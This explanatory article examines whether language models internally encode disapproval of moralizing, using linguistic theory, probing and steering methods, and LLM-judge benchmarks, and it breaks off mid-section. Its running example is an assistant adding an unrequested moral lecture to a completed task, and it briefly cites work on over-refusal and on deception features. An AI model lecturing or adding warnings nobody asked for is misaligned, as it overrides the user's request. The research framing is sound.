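# How language models internally represent disapproval of moralizing, and what it means for assistant tone

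## What moralizing is, and what it means for a model to represent disapproval of it

Moralizing means invoking moral values to judge someone or to press a demand on them, especially when they did not ask. People often resent it from one another and from AI assistants, the chat programs that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build on large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of human writing to predict the next piece of text. That writing includes many people telling others to stop preaching, so a model that predicts it well may represent this dislike internally, in the numbers it computes. Researchers have methods for finding such representations. No published study appears to have isolated this one, though several come close.

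Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a text message cancelling dinner with her sister, using the false excuse that she is ill. The assistant writes the message and adds that honesty matters in families. The user replies that she only asked for a text and didn't want a sermon.

She may well agree that honesty matters in families, but she objects to the assistant telling her so when she had asked for something else. Disapproval of moralizing is a negative judgement of another speaker's moralizing, which is itself a judgement. Linguists have tools for separating the two, chiefly the appraisal framework and the stance triangle.

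### Moral content, moralizing and preachiness

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as moralizing when it uses a moral value to support a demand or position. The corpus contains German passages from sources as different as parliamentary debates and Wikipedia discussions. Every passage includes at least one entry from a dictionary of about 3,000 words that tend to signal morality, and annotators decided which passages moralized. One passage complains that a mayor keeps silent about child poverty while championing prestige projects, and that politicians should answer for the waste. Another reports that researchers collected data on child poverty. Both mention the same moral problem, but only the first moralizes. Annotators found moralizing in 18 percent of passages in the larger part of the corpus and 45 percent in the test portion. Becker and colleagues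 attribute the gap mainly to the extra rounds of checking that the test portion received.

One reason is that the demand often goes unspoken. Becker and colleagues found an implicit demand in 47 percent of cases. For example, a writer notes that women still earn less than men although the constitution promises equality, and leaves the reader to infer "so pay them equally". Similarly, the assistant's remark that "Honesty matters in families" is a general statement that hardly anyone would dispute, but when it is attached to a lie the user has just requested, it amounts to "you should not send this".

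"Preachy" is a negative label that listeners put on moralizing they find unwelcome or superior in tone, so it describes their judgment as much as the speaker's conduct. Users had applied it to an earlier ChatGPT model, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). Philosophers face the same difficulty with "moralism", which Vaccarezza and Zuolo (2025), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, treat as an unavoidably evaluative term. They trace the negative judgment to two sources. The first is a failure in the relation between two people, when one claims an authority over the other that she does not have. The second is an error of substance, when she brings morality into matters that taste or manners should decide, demands more than duty requires, or refuses all exceptions. Mieth and Rosenthal, in *Spielarten des Moralismus*, similarly separate excessive content from excessive form, quoting the philosopher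 Julia Driver's phrase "the imposition of excessive values or the excessive imposition of values".

The user's word "sermon" could mean that a white lie about a headache is not a moral matter, or that it is one but is none of a chatbot's business. Vaccarezza and Zuolo also repeat a list, from the philosophy of blame, of the conditions a person must meet to have the standing to blame another. The wrong must be the blamer's business, the two people must be contemporaries, and the blamer must neither have done the same thing nor be complicit in the wrong. If these conditions apply to software at all, the assistant fails the last one because it wrote the lie.

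*The Problem with Moralism* argues that moralism is a vice because unwarranted moral criticism weakens the force of warranted criticism. Users who learn to skip an assistant's moral remarks about a dinner will probably also skip its remarks about a forged signature.

Moral content, moralizing and unwelcomeness can each occur without the others. The table varies what the assistant adds to its reply.

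| What the assistant adds | Moral content | Moralizing | Unwelcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Honesty matters in families" | yes | yes, with the demand implied | yes |
| A summary of Kant on lying, which the user requested for an essay | yes | no | no |
| "You owe her the truth", after the user asks whether she is behaving badly | yes | yes | probably not |
| "Are you sure you want to send this?" | none in the words | arguably | quite possibly |
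| An unrequested list of flu symptoms | no | no | yes |

An assistant lectures when it moralizes in an answer, whether or not it also refuses the request. The dinner assistant lectured while complying in full, whereas an assistant that said only "I can't write that" would have refused without lecturing.

### Four things that "represents disapproval" could mean

The simplest kind of representation is a *detector of moralizing*, an internal state that differs reliably between text that moralizes and text that does not. Such a detector can be accurate and still neutral, just as a person can recognize sonnets without liking or disliking them.

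A model might also encode that some person in the text dislikes being moralized at (*attributed disapproval*). This would help it predict text, because an annoyed person writes differently from a contented one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make that argument about emotions in general in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 encodes the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, and that neither encoding is specific to the user or the assistant. A strong internal signal for annoyance at being moralized at could therefore concern the user, or a teenager in a novel that the user has pasted in.

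*Operative disapproval* is a negative evaluation that affects what the assistant itself writes. As the model writes its reply about the dinner, the remark on honesty becomes a likely continuation. Something in the model's internal state represents the remark as objectionable moralizing, which makes the model less likely to write it. If this is a real evaluation of moralizing, the same representation should also appear when the model assesses someone else's moralizing.

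The remaining possibility is *trained avoidance*, in which the model avoids moralizing without any such evaluation. Developers can reward answers without moral asides until the model stops producing them, and this training may only make certain sentences less likely in certain places. Similarly, a model can learn to use British spelling without representing American spelling as bad.

Operative disapproval and trained avoidance would look identical in the dinner conversation, because in either case the user would get only her text message. Attributed disapproval is also easy to mistake for operative disapproval, but a model can represent that the user hates sermons and still deliver one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction about the representations of deception found inside an earlier Claude model, warning that knowing about lies,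 being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

None of the four implies that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that arise from internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that these patterns do not imply subjective experience. Likewise, "disapproval" here refers only to a role in producing text.

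### Reading a concept from activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and the layer adds its results to these numbers. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* describes activations as the intermediate numbers that a model uses to compute its output text.

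A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space, just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper. Nobody can draw a space with that many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. A single number in the list is usually a poor guide to meaning because it often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for a direction, a line through the space along which a concept appears to vary. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and cites a fair number of counterexamples.

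The simplest way to find a direction is to collect texts that have some property (set A) and texts that lack it (set B), average the activations h in each set, and subtract:

v = mean(h | A) − mean(h | B)

Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers. Two answers containing a sermon give the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two without one give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, 4).

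To read the concept from a new answer, the researcher projects its activation onto v, which measures how far along the direction it lies:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

The length of v is 5. For a new answer with h = (5, 3), the projection is (5 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 5.4. The sermon average projects to 7 and the other average to 2. Their midpoint is 4.5, so the new answer falls on the sermon side. A probe is a simple classifier or projection of this kind. Researchers often find a probe's direction by fitting labelled examples instead of subtracting averages, but they use the probe in the same way.

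In practice, researchers add precautions. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations from the fiftieth token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across emotions. Some of the resulting vectors responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies the same subtraction to character traits, comparing responses in which a model displays a trait on instruction with responses in which it does not. Its 53 traits include "impolite", "sycophantic" and "ethical", but not "preachy" or "moralizing".

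What v can represent depends on the choice of A and B. If A contains sermons and B contains plain answers, v will at best detect moralizing. If the sermons are also longer, or are all about families, v will pick up length or families as well. Finding a direction for disapproval would require comparing texts in which listeners object to a sermon with texts in which they accept the same sermon. Even that comparison would first target attributed disapproval, which is the disapproval the model ascribes to the listeners.

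Subtracting averages works only for a concept that the researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, does not have this limit. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset and the weights f are zero or positive. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights (for directions of length 1), which keeps most weights at zero. Suppose b is zero and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a total weight of 7. It also equals 5 times the third direction, for a total weight of 5. The penalty is therefore lower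 when the single third feature is used, and in this toy model that feature points the same way as the sermon direction v.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The features come without names, so someone has to read the texts that activate a feature and propose what concept it represents. Templeton and colleagues then test whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly. A feature that responds only to sermons might still miss half of them, and Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds whenever its concept is present.

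### Reading and intervening

An accurate probe shows that information about a concept is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may be tracking something that only correlates with the concept. A complex enough probe may even find patterns in noise, so careful studies also train one on random labels and check how well it does.

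The features a probe relies on can differ greatly from those the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare the two sets in the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Disabling features that the sets shared flipped the model's output up to 27 percent of the time. Disabling the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it 6 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for random features, and mostly disturbed the probe's reading. Models can also use information that probes barely detect. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping activations at some places in the middle layers changed the answer, even though probes recovered little information about the count there.

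Finding out whether the model uses a direction takes an intervention. The usual one is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. With h = (5, 3), v = (3, 4) and α = −0.5, the new activation is (3.5, 1), and its projection drops from 5.4 to 2.9, below the midpoint of 4.5. With α = 0.5, the new activation is (6.5, 5), which projects to 7.9. A researcher can also delete the component along v, which turns (5, 3) into (1.76, −1.32), with a projection of zero. These changes in the probe's reading follow from arithmetic, but the model's words may not change, so steering tests whether moving the activation along v affects what the model writes.

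Sofroniew and colleagues carried out both steps on Claude's stated preferences. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the scoring system used in chess. They first read the model's activations. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" direction more tended to have lower ratings (−0.74). They then steered along each direction while the model processed half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlations from the first step predicted the effects of steering well.

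For the dinner message, a researcher could try to distinguish operative disapproval from trained avoidance by subtracting a direction for disapproval of moralizing while the model writes. If the line about honesty came back and the rest of the answer stayed the same, that would be good evidence of operative disapproval. If nothing changed, trained avoidance would be more likely but not certain, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place, a possibility that Barez and colleagues raise about deleting information from activations. They also warn that one intervention can change several features at once, and that a direction that works in one setting may fail in another. Subtracting the direction might make the assistant chattier in general, so the researcher would have to check whether other remarks came back along with the one about honesty.

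## How linguists describe moral judgement and stance

A researcher choosing texts that show disapproval of moralizing needs to know what kind of evaluation the listener's objection is and what it targets. Linguistics and sociology offer three tools for this. The appraisal framework classifies evaluative language. The stance triangle describes who evaluates what, and how that positions the two speakers relative to each other. The theory of face explains why people can resent moral criticism that they agree with.

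### The appraisal framework

*The Language of Evaluation* (Martin and White, 2005) divides evaluative language into attitude, engagement and graduation. Attitude is the evaluation itself, engagement is how a speaker treats other possible views, and graduation is the strength of the wording.

Attitude comes in three kinds. Affect is emotion, as in "she was upset". Judgement evaluates people's behaviour and character, as in "it was unfair of her". Appreciation evaluates things, as in "a dull dinner". Martin and White suggest thinking of judgement as feelings about behaviour that a community has turned into rules about how to act, and of appreciation as feelings about things that it has turned into criteria of worth, like those used to award grades and prizes.

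Judgement divides again, into social esteem and social sanction:

| Group | Type | Question | Praise | Criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Esteem | Normality | How special? | lucky, fashionable | odd, dated |
| Esteem | Capacity | How capable? | clever, expert | naive, incompetent |
| Esteem | Tenacity | How dependable? | brave, loyal | rash, unreliable |
| Sanction | Veracity | How honest? | truthful, frank | deceitful, manipulative |
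| Sanction | Propriety | How far beyond reproach? | fair, humble | unjust, arrogant, rude |

Communities tend to police esteem through gossip and jokes, and they tend to police sanction through written rules with penalties. Martin and White remark that someone with too much negative esteem may need a therapist, and someone with too much negative sanction may need a lawyer. Moralizing belongs mainly to sanction. If the dinner assistant had added "Your sister will see through that", it would have criticized the user's skill at lying, which is a matter of capacity, rather than her morals. Michele Zappavigna has since used the framework to study how chatbots word their refusals.

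The framework also connects moral judgements to demands. Martin and White arrange sentences on a scale from the command "Go", through "You should go" and "It's expected you'll go", to "It'd be unfair for you to go" and words such as "selfish" and "rude". In the dinner example, the scale would run from "Tell her the truth" through "You should tell her the truth" to "It would be dishonest not to". A speaker can start anywhere on this scale and leave the listener to infer the rest. This helps explain why Becker and colleagues found so many moralizing passages with only an implicit demand.

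Engagement concerns how much room a speaker leaves for disagreement. A bare assertion such as "Honesty matters in families" acknowledges no other view. Other wordings do acknowledge one, and they can either make room for it or shut it out:

- "Some people feel that honesty matters in families" makes room, because it attributes the view to somebody who might be wrong.
- "You may feel better if you tell her" makes room by presenting one possibility among several.
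- "Of course, honesty matters in families" shuts dissent out, because anyone who disagrees is now at odds with what everybody supposedly knows.

"You should" and "you must" also count as making room for other views. Martin and White argue that "You must turn out the lights" presents the demand as the speaker's own assessment, while "Turn out the lights" allows for no alternative. By the same reasoning, "I think you should tell her the truth" leaves the user more room than "Honesty matters in families", although it sounds more direct. The user can answer "Well, I don't" to the first, but the second is harder to dispute because it isn't presented as anyone's opinion. This may be one reason why a remark can sound superior even when it contains no accusing words.

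Graduation has two parts, force and focus. Force raises or lowers intensity, either with a separate word ("slightly rude", "extremely rude") or with a stronger or weaker verb (water "trickles", "flows" or "floods"). Focus makes a category sharper or vaguer, as in "a real sermon" and "a sermon of sorts". A user who says that an answer was "kind of preachy" has softened her criticism, which Martin and White would read as conciliatory towards anyone who thinks the answer was fine.

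### The stance triangle

The linguist John Du Bois presented the stance triangle in a chapter of Englebretson's *Stancetaking in Discourse* (2007). Its corners are two speakers and an object, which can be anything they talk about. In *Taking a stance on emotion*, Du Bois and Kärkkäinen (2012) describe taking a stance as a single act in which people evaluate something, thereby position themselves, and thereby align with one another.

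Suppose Ann leaves the cinema and says "That was horrible". She has evaluated the film and positioned herself as a person who dislikes such films. Ben replies "It wasn't that bad". Culkin (2021) explains in *How Does the Internet Impact Your Stance?* that the second speaker also evaluates the object, and so takes up a position relative to the first. Ben's stance differs slightly from Ann's. Du Bois and Kärkkäinen treat alignment as a matter of degree, and note that speakers keep adjusting how much their stances differ, often without making the exact difference clear.

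Some utterances make the speaker's position explicit. When a speaker says "I'm so glad" in a recorded conversation Du Bois quotes, the speaker is choosing a point on an emotional scale. In Du Bois's other example, "I don't know", the scale is knowledge.

The sides of the triangle can vary separately. *Stance-taking and participation framework in museum commenting platforms* (2019) examined 3,064 texts that visitors wrote at the Florida Holocaust Museum. It found that the writers shared moral indignation at the Holocaust and aligned with the museum, but positioned themselves differently. People who agree on a moral verdict can therefore claim different roles in delivering it. The dinner user likewise refuses the role of someone who needs reminding.

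### Face

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in his essay *On Face-Work* (1955), used "face" for the favourable image of themselves that people claim during an encounter. People can keep face only if others accept that image, so they ordinarily help to protect one another's face as well as their own. For example, the user's excuse to her sister, "I'm ill", protects the sister's face by sparing her from hearing "I'd rather not see you tonight".

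Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), divide face into *positive face*, the desire for others' approval, and *negative face*, the desire to act without interference. Criticism threatens positive face, while orders, advice and reminders threaten negative face. Moralizing tends to threaten both, because it finds fault with someone and presses her to act differently. A user who asks "Am I behaving badly?" has invited judgement and so accepted some of the risk to her face. If she hasn't asked, the speaker also claims a right to judge her that she never gave.

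Brown and Levinson add up the weight of a threat like this:

W = D + P + R

The weight of a remark is D + P + R, where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the remark counts as in their culture. The formula is meant as a rough guide to how people choose their words. Suppose each term runs from 1 to 5 and a remark about honesty has R = 3. From a close friend, with D = 1 and P = 1, the remark has a weight of 5. From a chatbot that the user barely knows and can close at any moment, with D = 4 and P = 4, it has a weight of 11.

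A polite speaker should be more indirect when the threat is heavier, and the mildest options are to hint or say nothing. Brown and Levinson count sweeping generalizations and proverbs as hints, because the hearer can decide whether the rule applies to her. By that standard, "Honesty matters in families" is a rather polite way to criticize someone. The hint fails here because the user has just asked for a lie to tell a family member, so it is hard to take the rule as being about anyone else. The assistant could have avoided the threat by sending only the text message.

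### Coding the dinner conversation

The table codes each clause with all three tools. The wording of the request and the draft message is illustrative.

| Clause | Appraisal | Stance | Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User: "Write my sister a text saying I'm ill" | No attitude in the words; a command | Treats the excuse as acceptable | Protects the sister |
| Assistant: "Sorry, I'm ill and can't make dinner" | "Sorry" is affect, in the user's voice | Aligns with the user by doing as she asked | Supports her plan |
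| Assistant: "Honesty matters in families" | Appreciation of honesty; implied criticism of the user's veracity; bare assertion | Evaluates the lie by implication; takes the position of moral adviser; moves away from the user | Hints at criticism and at a demand |
| User: "I only asked for a text" | No attitude in the words; "only" implies criticism | Evaluates the remark as surplus; takes the position of the person who sets the task | Reclaims her freedom from interference |
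| User: "I didn't want a sermon" | Desire, negated; "sermon" implies criticism of the assistant's propriety; raised force | Evaluates the remark; rejects the position of someone who needs advice; moves away from the assistant | Restores her own face and threatens the assistant's, if it has one |

Nobody in this quarrel uses an explicit word of judgement about a person. The assistant's remark is about honesty, which is abstract, so it is literally an appreciation and only implies criticism of the user. A search for words like "wrong" or "dishonest" would miss the quarrel.

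Martin and White rank evaluations by how much they leave to the reader, using statements about the treatment of Indigenous Australians as examples. "It was our ignorance and our prejudice" states a judgement outright. "We fenced them in like sheep" provokes one through a metaphor. "We smashed their way of life" signals one through an intense verb, and "we brought the diseases" only reports an event that readers can judge for themselves. "Sermon" is also a metaphor, so it belongs with "fenced them in like sheep". The "only" in "I only asked for a text" marks a departure from what she expected, which Martin and White place near "smashed". The remark about honesty leaves the most to the reader, as "we brought the diseases" does.

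"Sermon" is also an exaggeration, because the assistant wrote only four words. Martin and White point out that a denial brings the denied idea into the conversation. When the British Heart Foundation says in an advertisement that there is nothing wrong with meat, bread and potatoes, it is answering people who think there is. Similarly, when the user says "I didn't want a sermon", she raises the possibility that she wanted moral guidance in order to dismiss it.

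Goffman treats a complaint of this kind as a challenge, which opens a short ritual of repair. The offender makes an offering such as an apology, the injured person accepts it, and the offender gives thanks. They can complete the ritual without mentioning honesty again.

### An evaluation of an evaluation

In the film example, Ann and Ben evaluate the same object. In the dinner conversation, the assistant evaluates the lie, and the user then evaluates what the assistant did. Du Bois's account allows for this change of object. Because speakers keep track of who is responsible for a stance, "the very act of taking a stance becomes fair game" for the next speaker.

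An evaluation can be written as a triple of evaluator, object and verdict:

E₁ = (assistant, the lie, bad)

E₂ = (user, the assistant's expressing E₁ to her, bad)

Disapproval of moralizing has the form of E₂, with one evaluation inside another. The two "bads" don't cancel out. From E₂ alone, nobody can tell what the user thinks of the lie, as a comparison of four possible replies makes clear:

| User's reply | Does she accept the criticism of the lie? | Does she accept the assistant's making it? |
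| --- | --- | --- |
| "You're right, I'll ring her instead" | yes | yes |
| "I see your point, but it's a harmless white lie" | no | yes |
| "I know, but I didn't want a sermon" | yes | no |
| "It's harmless, and nobody asked you" | no | no |

Only the last two replies express disapproval of moralizing. The second expresses moral disagreement, though it can sound just as irritable. A representation that tracked only negative feeling, or disagreement with the previous speaker, would probably respond to both the second and third replies. A representation of disapproval of moralizing should distinguish the last two replies from the first two, whatever the user thinks about lying.

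The wording often shows which object a speaker has in mind. Du Bois found many pairs of stances in conversation where the second speaker reuses the structure of the first. A user who replied "Honesty isn't everything in families" would be echoing the assistant to dispute its claim. "I didn't want a sermon" reuses none of the assistant's wording. It labels the entire remark with a single noun, which lets the user reject the remark without discussing what it said.

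People often argue on both levels at once. *Confronting blackface* analyses a televised Dutch panel about a possible court ban on public St Nicholas festivities, which feature the blackface character Black Pete. The panellists disagreed over whether the character was racist and over the terms of the debate, including whether the criticism was acceptable at all. A reply from such a panel may fit the bottom row of the table, and an analyst who recorded only "disagrees" would miss the speaker's objection to the terms of the debate.

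A user who says "It's arrogant of you to lecture me" is arguably moralizing back, because she appeals to a standard of conduct. A detector of moralizing might therefore respond to her complaint as strongly as to the remark that provoked it.

### What kind of evaluation "preachy" is

"Preachy" could be a judgement of the speaker's conduct, an appreciation of the text or a report of the listener's irritation. Martin and White offer a test sentence for each kind of attitude, and "preachy" fits two of the three:

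- Judgement: "It was preachy of the assistant to add that" sounds natural.
- Appreciation: "I consider the answer preachy" sounds natural too.
- Affect: "I feel preachy about the answer" fails, because it would mean that the user feels like preaching.

The word "preachy" doesn't name an emotion. A listener can call a speech preachy while laughing at it, or on behalf of someone else who had to sit through it. Listeners who use the word are usually irritated, but a listener who says she *resents* the lecture is reporting that irritation. Martin and White treat "resentful" as a hybrid that expresses both an emotion and disapproval of someone's behaviour.

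It is harder to decide whether "preachy" evaluates conduct or text. One test is to keep the text the same and change the situation. If a user requests five proverbs about family life and "Honesty matters in families" is one of them, hardly anyone would call the assistant preachy. The words are the same as in the dinner conversation, so the label must depend on something else, probably the authority that the speaker assumes over the listener. On that reading, "preachy" is a judgement of propriety, close to "arrogant". But people also call novels preachy without thinking about the novelist. Martin and White account for such cases. In cricket, "a responsible innings" evaluates the innings and implies that the batsman was responsible. "A preachy answer" would likewise evaluate the answer and imply a judgement of whoever gave it.

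Judgement of conduct therefore seems the best basic reading. Each reading leads to a different expectation about what a model would encode:

| Reading of "preachy" | Representations it should resemble | What should make it stronger or weaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement of conduct | arrogant, condescending, rude | who is speaking to whom, and whether the listener asked |
| Appreciation of the text | trite, tedious, long-winded | the wording, whoever uses it |
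| Report of irritation | annoyed, fed up | the listener's mood and aims |

On the conduct reading, the sentence about honesty should activate the representation after a request for a text message but not after a request for moral advice. On the text reading, it should activate the representation equally after either request. On the irritation reading, the model encodes that a particular person is annoyed, something like the attributed disapproval described earlier, so an unrequested list of flu symptoms might produce much the same signal as a sermon. These predictions are inferences from how English speakers use "preachy". A model may blend all three readings, since the word describes both speakers and texts in its training data, often alongside annoyance.

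In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) consider the test sentences inadequate for precise classification. They note that people often mistake judgement for appreciation, because a word usually associated with one can express the other. The linguistics students who annotated talks for their study did not reach high agreement.

The appraisal framework in linguistics is easily confused with *cognitive appraisal*, the psychological term for the process by which a person assesses an event and so comes to feel an emotion about it. Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed the psychological idea in the 1960s. In their kind of account, the user gets annoyed because she wanted something simple, something else got in the way, and she holds the assistant responsible. The handbook article *Appraisal* (2010) describes the linguistic framework as a way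 of analysing evaluation in texts and the social functions that evaluation serves. If the user closes the window without replying, a psychologist could still explain her annoyance, but a linguist would have no reply to analyse. In a study that reports finding "appraisal" in a model's activations, the word could have either sense, and only the linguistic sense concerns how one speaker evaluates another's words.

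### Implied meaning, context and culture

The framework is weakest on implied evaluation, which makes up almost all of the dinner conversation. Whether "Honesty matters in families" criticizes the user depends partly on the reader. Martin and White distinguish readers who go along with a text's values from those who resist them, and they ask analysts to state which kind of reading they are giving. A reader who sees nothing wrong with white lies may feel strongly criticized or may take the remark as small talk. Both readings are defensible, so a dataset of "moralizing" answers will contain some of its annotators' own views about lying.

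Evaluation also spreads from one sentence to the next, so labelling sentences one at a time would miss some of it. Martin and White discuss a passage about school doors painted by Warlpiri elders in Australia, in which the word "achievement" could at first mean merely that someone had finished a job, but after several sentences of praise is plainly a compliment. Context can also make a kind sentence sound unkind. "I hope you feel better soon" is kind in most conversations, but if the dinner assistant wrote it straight after the line about honesty, the user would probably take it as sarcasm.

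Whether a word expresses approval or disapproval also depends on what it describes and which community uses it. Martin and White warn against using their word lists as a dictionary, since "slow" is a criticism of a pupil but a recommendation for food. In *Enhancing LLM Interpretation of Appraisals in Spanish Digital Discourse*, Sikorskii and Carrio-Pastor (2025) note that "traditional" can be praise in conservative Spanish debate and criticism in progressive debate, while "radical" can do the reverse. Similarly, in English, "Don't preach" is a complaint, but "Preach!", which comes from Black American churches, encourages a speaker.

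Martin and White acknowledge that research on appraisal had concentrated on English. Brown and Levinson, by contrast, considered face universal. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto objected in 1988 that negative face, the desire for freedom from interference, fits Japanese poorly because Japanese speakers attend more to their place in a group. If she is right, the complaint "I only asked for a text" assumes an idea of personal territory that some users won't share, and they may object to moralizing for other reasons or not at all.

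## How well models recognize and rate moralizing

Companies can't have people read millions of answers to measure how often an assistant lectures, so they often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores other models' answers. The judge may have to spot moralizing, predict how users will react to it, or decide whether an answer that moralizes is better than one that doesn't. A judge that is good at one of these tasks isn't necessarily good at the others; for example, it can correctly label an answer as preachy and still give it the higher score.

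### Recognizing moralizing

Becker and colleagues tested recognition on their German corpus, which draws about equally on seven genres: letters to the editor, interviews, commentaries, court reports, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia discussions and non-fiction books. Annotators identified the values, demands and protagonists in each moralizing passage. The values fall into pairs such as care and harm, or fairness and cheating. The annotators wrote out any demand that was only implied. The protagonists are the people or institutions that make the demand, receive it, or stand to gain or lose by it. In the dinner conversation, the assistant makes the demand, the user receives it, and her sister stands to gain.

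Before this, two annotators had independently decided whether each passage moralized at all. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each annotator called a fifth of the passages moralizing, they would agree by chance on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 percent. They would have to agree on 91 percent to reach a kappa of 0.71.

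Five models labelled the test passages under seven versions of the instructions, and the table shows three of those versions. The scores are macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for moralizing and non-moralizing passages. F1 combines precision (the share of passages a model puts in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of passages belonging to a category that the model finds). A perfect score is 1.

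| Model | Minimal instructions | Detailed step-by-step instructions | The same, plus ten examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command A (Cohere) | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Detailed instructions improved every model's results, while the ten examples clearly helped only Llama. The best result in the experiment was 0.78, from Command A with instructions based on the annotators' manual. The detailed instructions include the corpus's definition of moralizing, which a model probably can't infer from a one-line prompt.

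People also had to learn the definition. On a subset of 150 passages, student assistants with a few months' experience found moralizing in 23 to 24 percent, experts in an average of 38 percent, and the models in 59 percent. The models often flagged passages that used words such as "duty" or "responsibility" neutrally or inside a quotation. When they missed a moralizing passage, it was usually because the writer had left the demand unstated. A model might therefore wrongly flag an assistant's summary of Kant on lying and miss the moralizing in "Honesty matters in families." All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

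The models seem much better at putting a demand into words than at deciding whether a passage makes one. Two raters scored 1,095 demands that the models had extracted or written for moralizing passages. The average score was 4.27 out of 5, with no notable difference between explicit and implicit demands.

Recognizing that a passage moralizes is also different from recognizing what kind of evaluation it contains. If "preachy" is a judgement of conduct, a model needs to distinguish judgement from affect (emotion) and appreciation (the evaluation of things). Imamovic and colleagues tested this on sentences from TED talks. Twenty-four linguistics students labelled 22 talks, and a senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences as a reference. The table gives the average agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two annotators.

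| Comparison | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students with one another | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B and researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

All of these figures are low. The models came closer to the researcher than the students did on all three kinds of attitude, but the reference labels are one linguist's reading, and the students weren't native speakers of English and didn't discuss their disagreements. The models found only 16 to 22 percent of the sentences that the researcher had labelled as judgement, and they labelled many of the rest as affect. Students sometimes did the same. For example, one speaker mentioned people who "just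 didn't really like the music". One student labelled the sentence as affect because it mentions a dislike, and another labelled it as judgement because the speaker is assessing those people. A model that makes this error might treat "I didn't want a sermon" as a report of the user's feelings and miss the criticism of the assistant.

Judges do better with obvious features. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused a task (a kappa of about 0.98) and fairly well on whether it had added a warning (0.75 to 0.80). They agreed only coarsely on the quality of the work. Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also reports moderate to high agreement between a GPT-5.5 judge and people on features of refusals.

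### Predicting how people will react

A model that recognizes moralizing may still fail to predict who will object to it. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested whether models can reproduce the reactions of particular communities. The researchers collected 9,947 comments that members of 207 Reddit communities posted under news articles about Covid-19 in 2020. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote comments on the same articles under three conditions: with only the article, with the article and the community's name, and with both plus the community's self-description and instructions to reason step by step. GPT-5 described the tone of each real or simulated comment with one adjective. The researchers grouped these adjectives by synonym and, more coarsely, by whether the attitude was positive, negative, or neutral or mixed.

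Knowing the community's name made Gemini 3.1 Pro much better at reproducing broad profiles, such as which communities tend to be more negative than others. For individual articles, the name made little difference:

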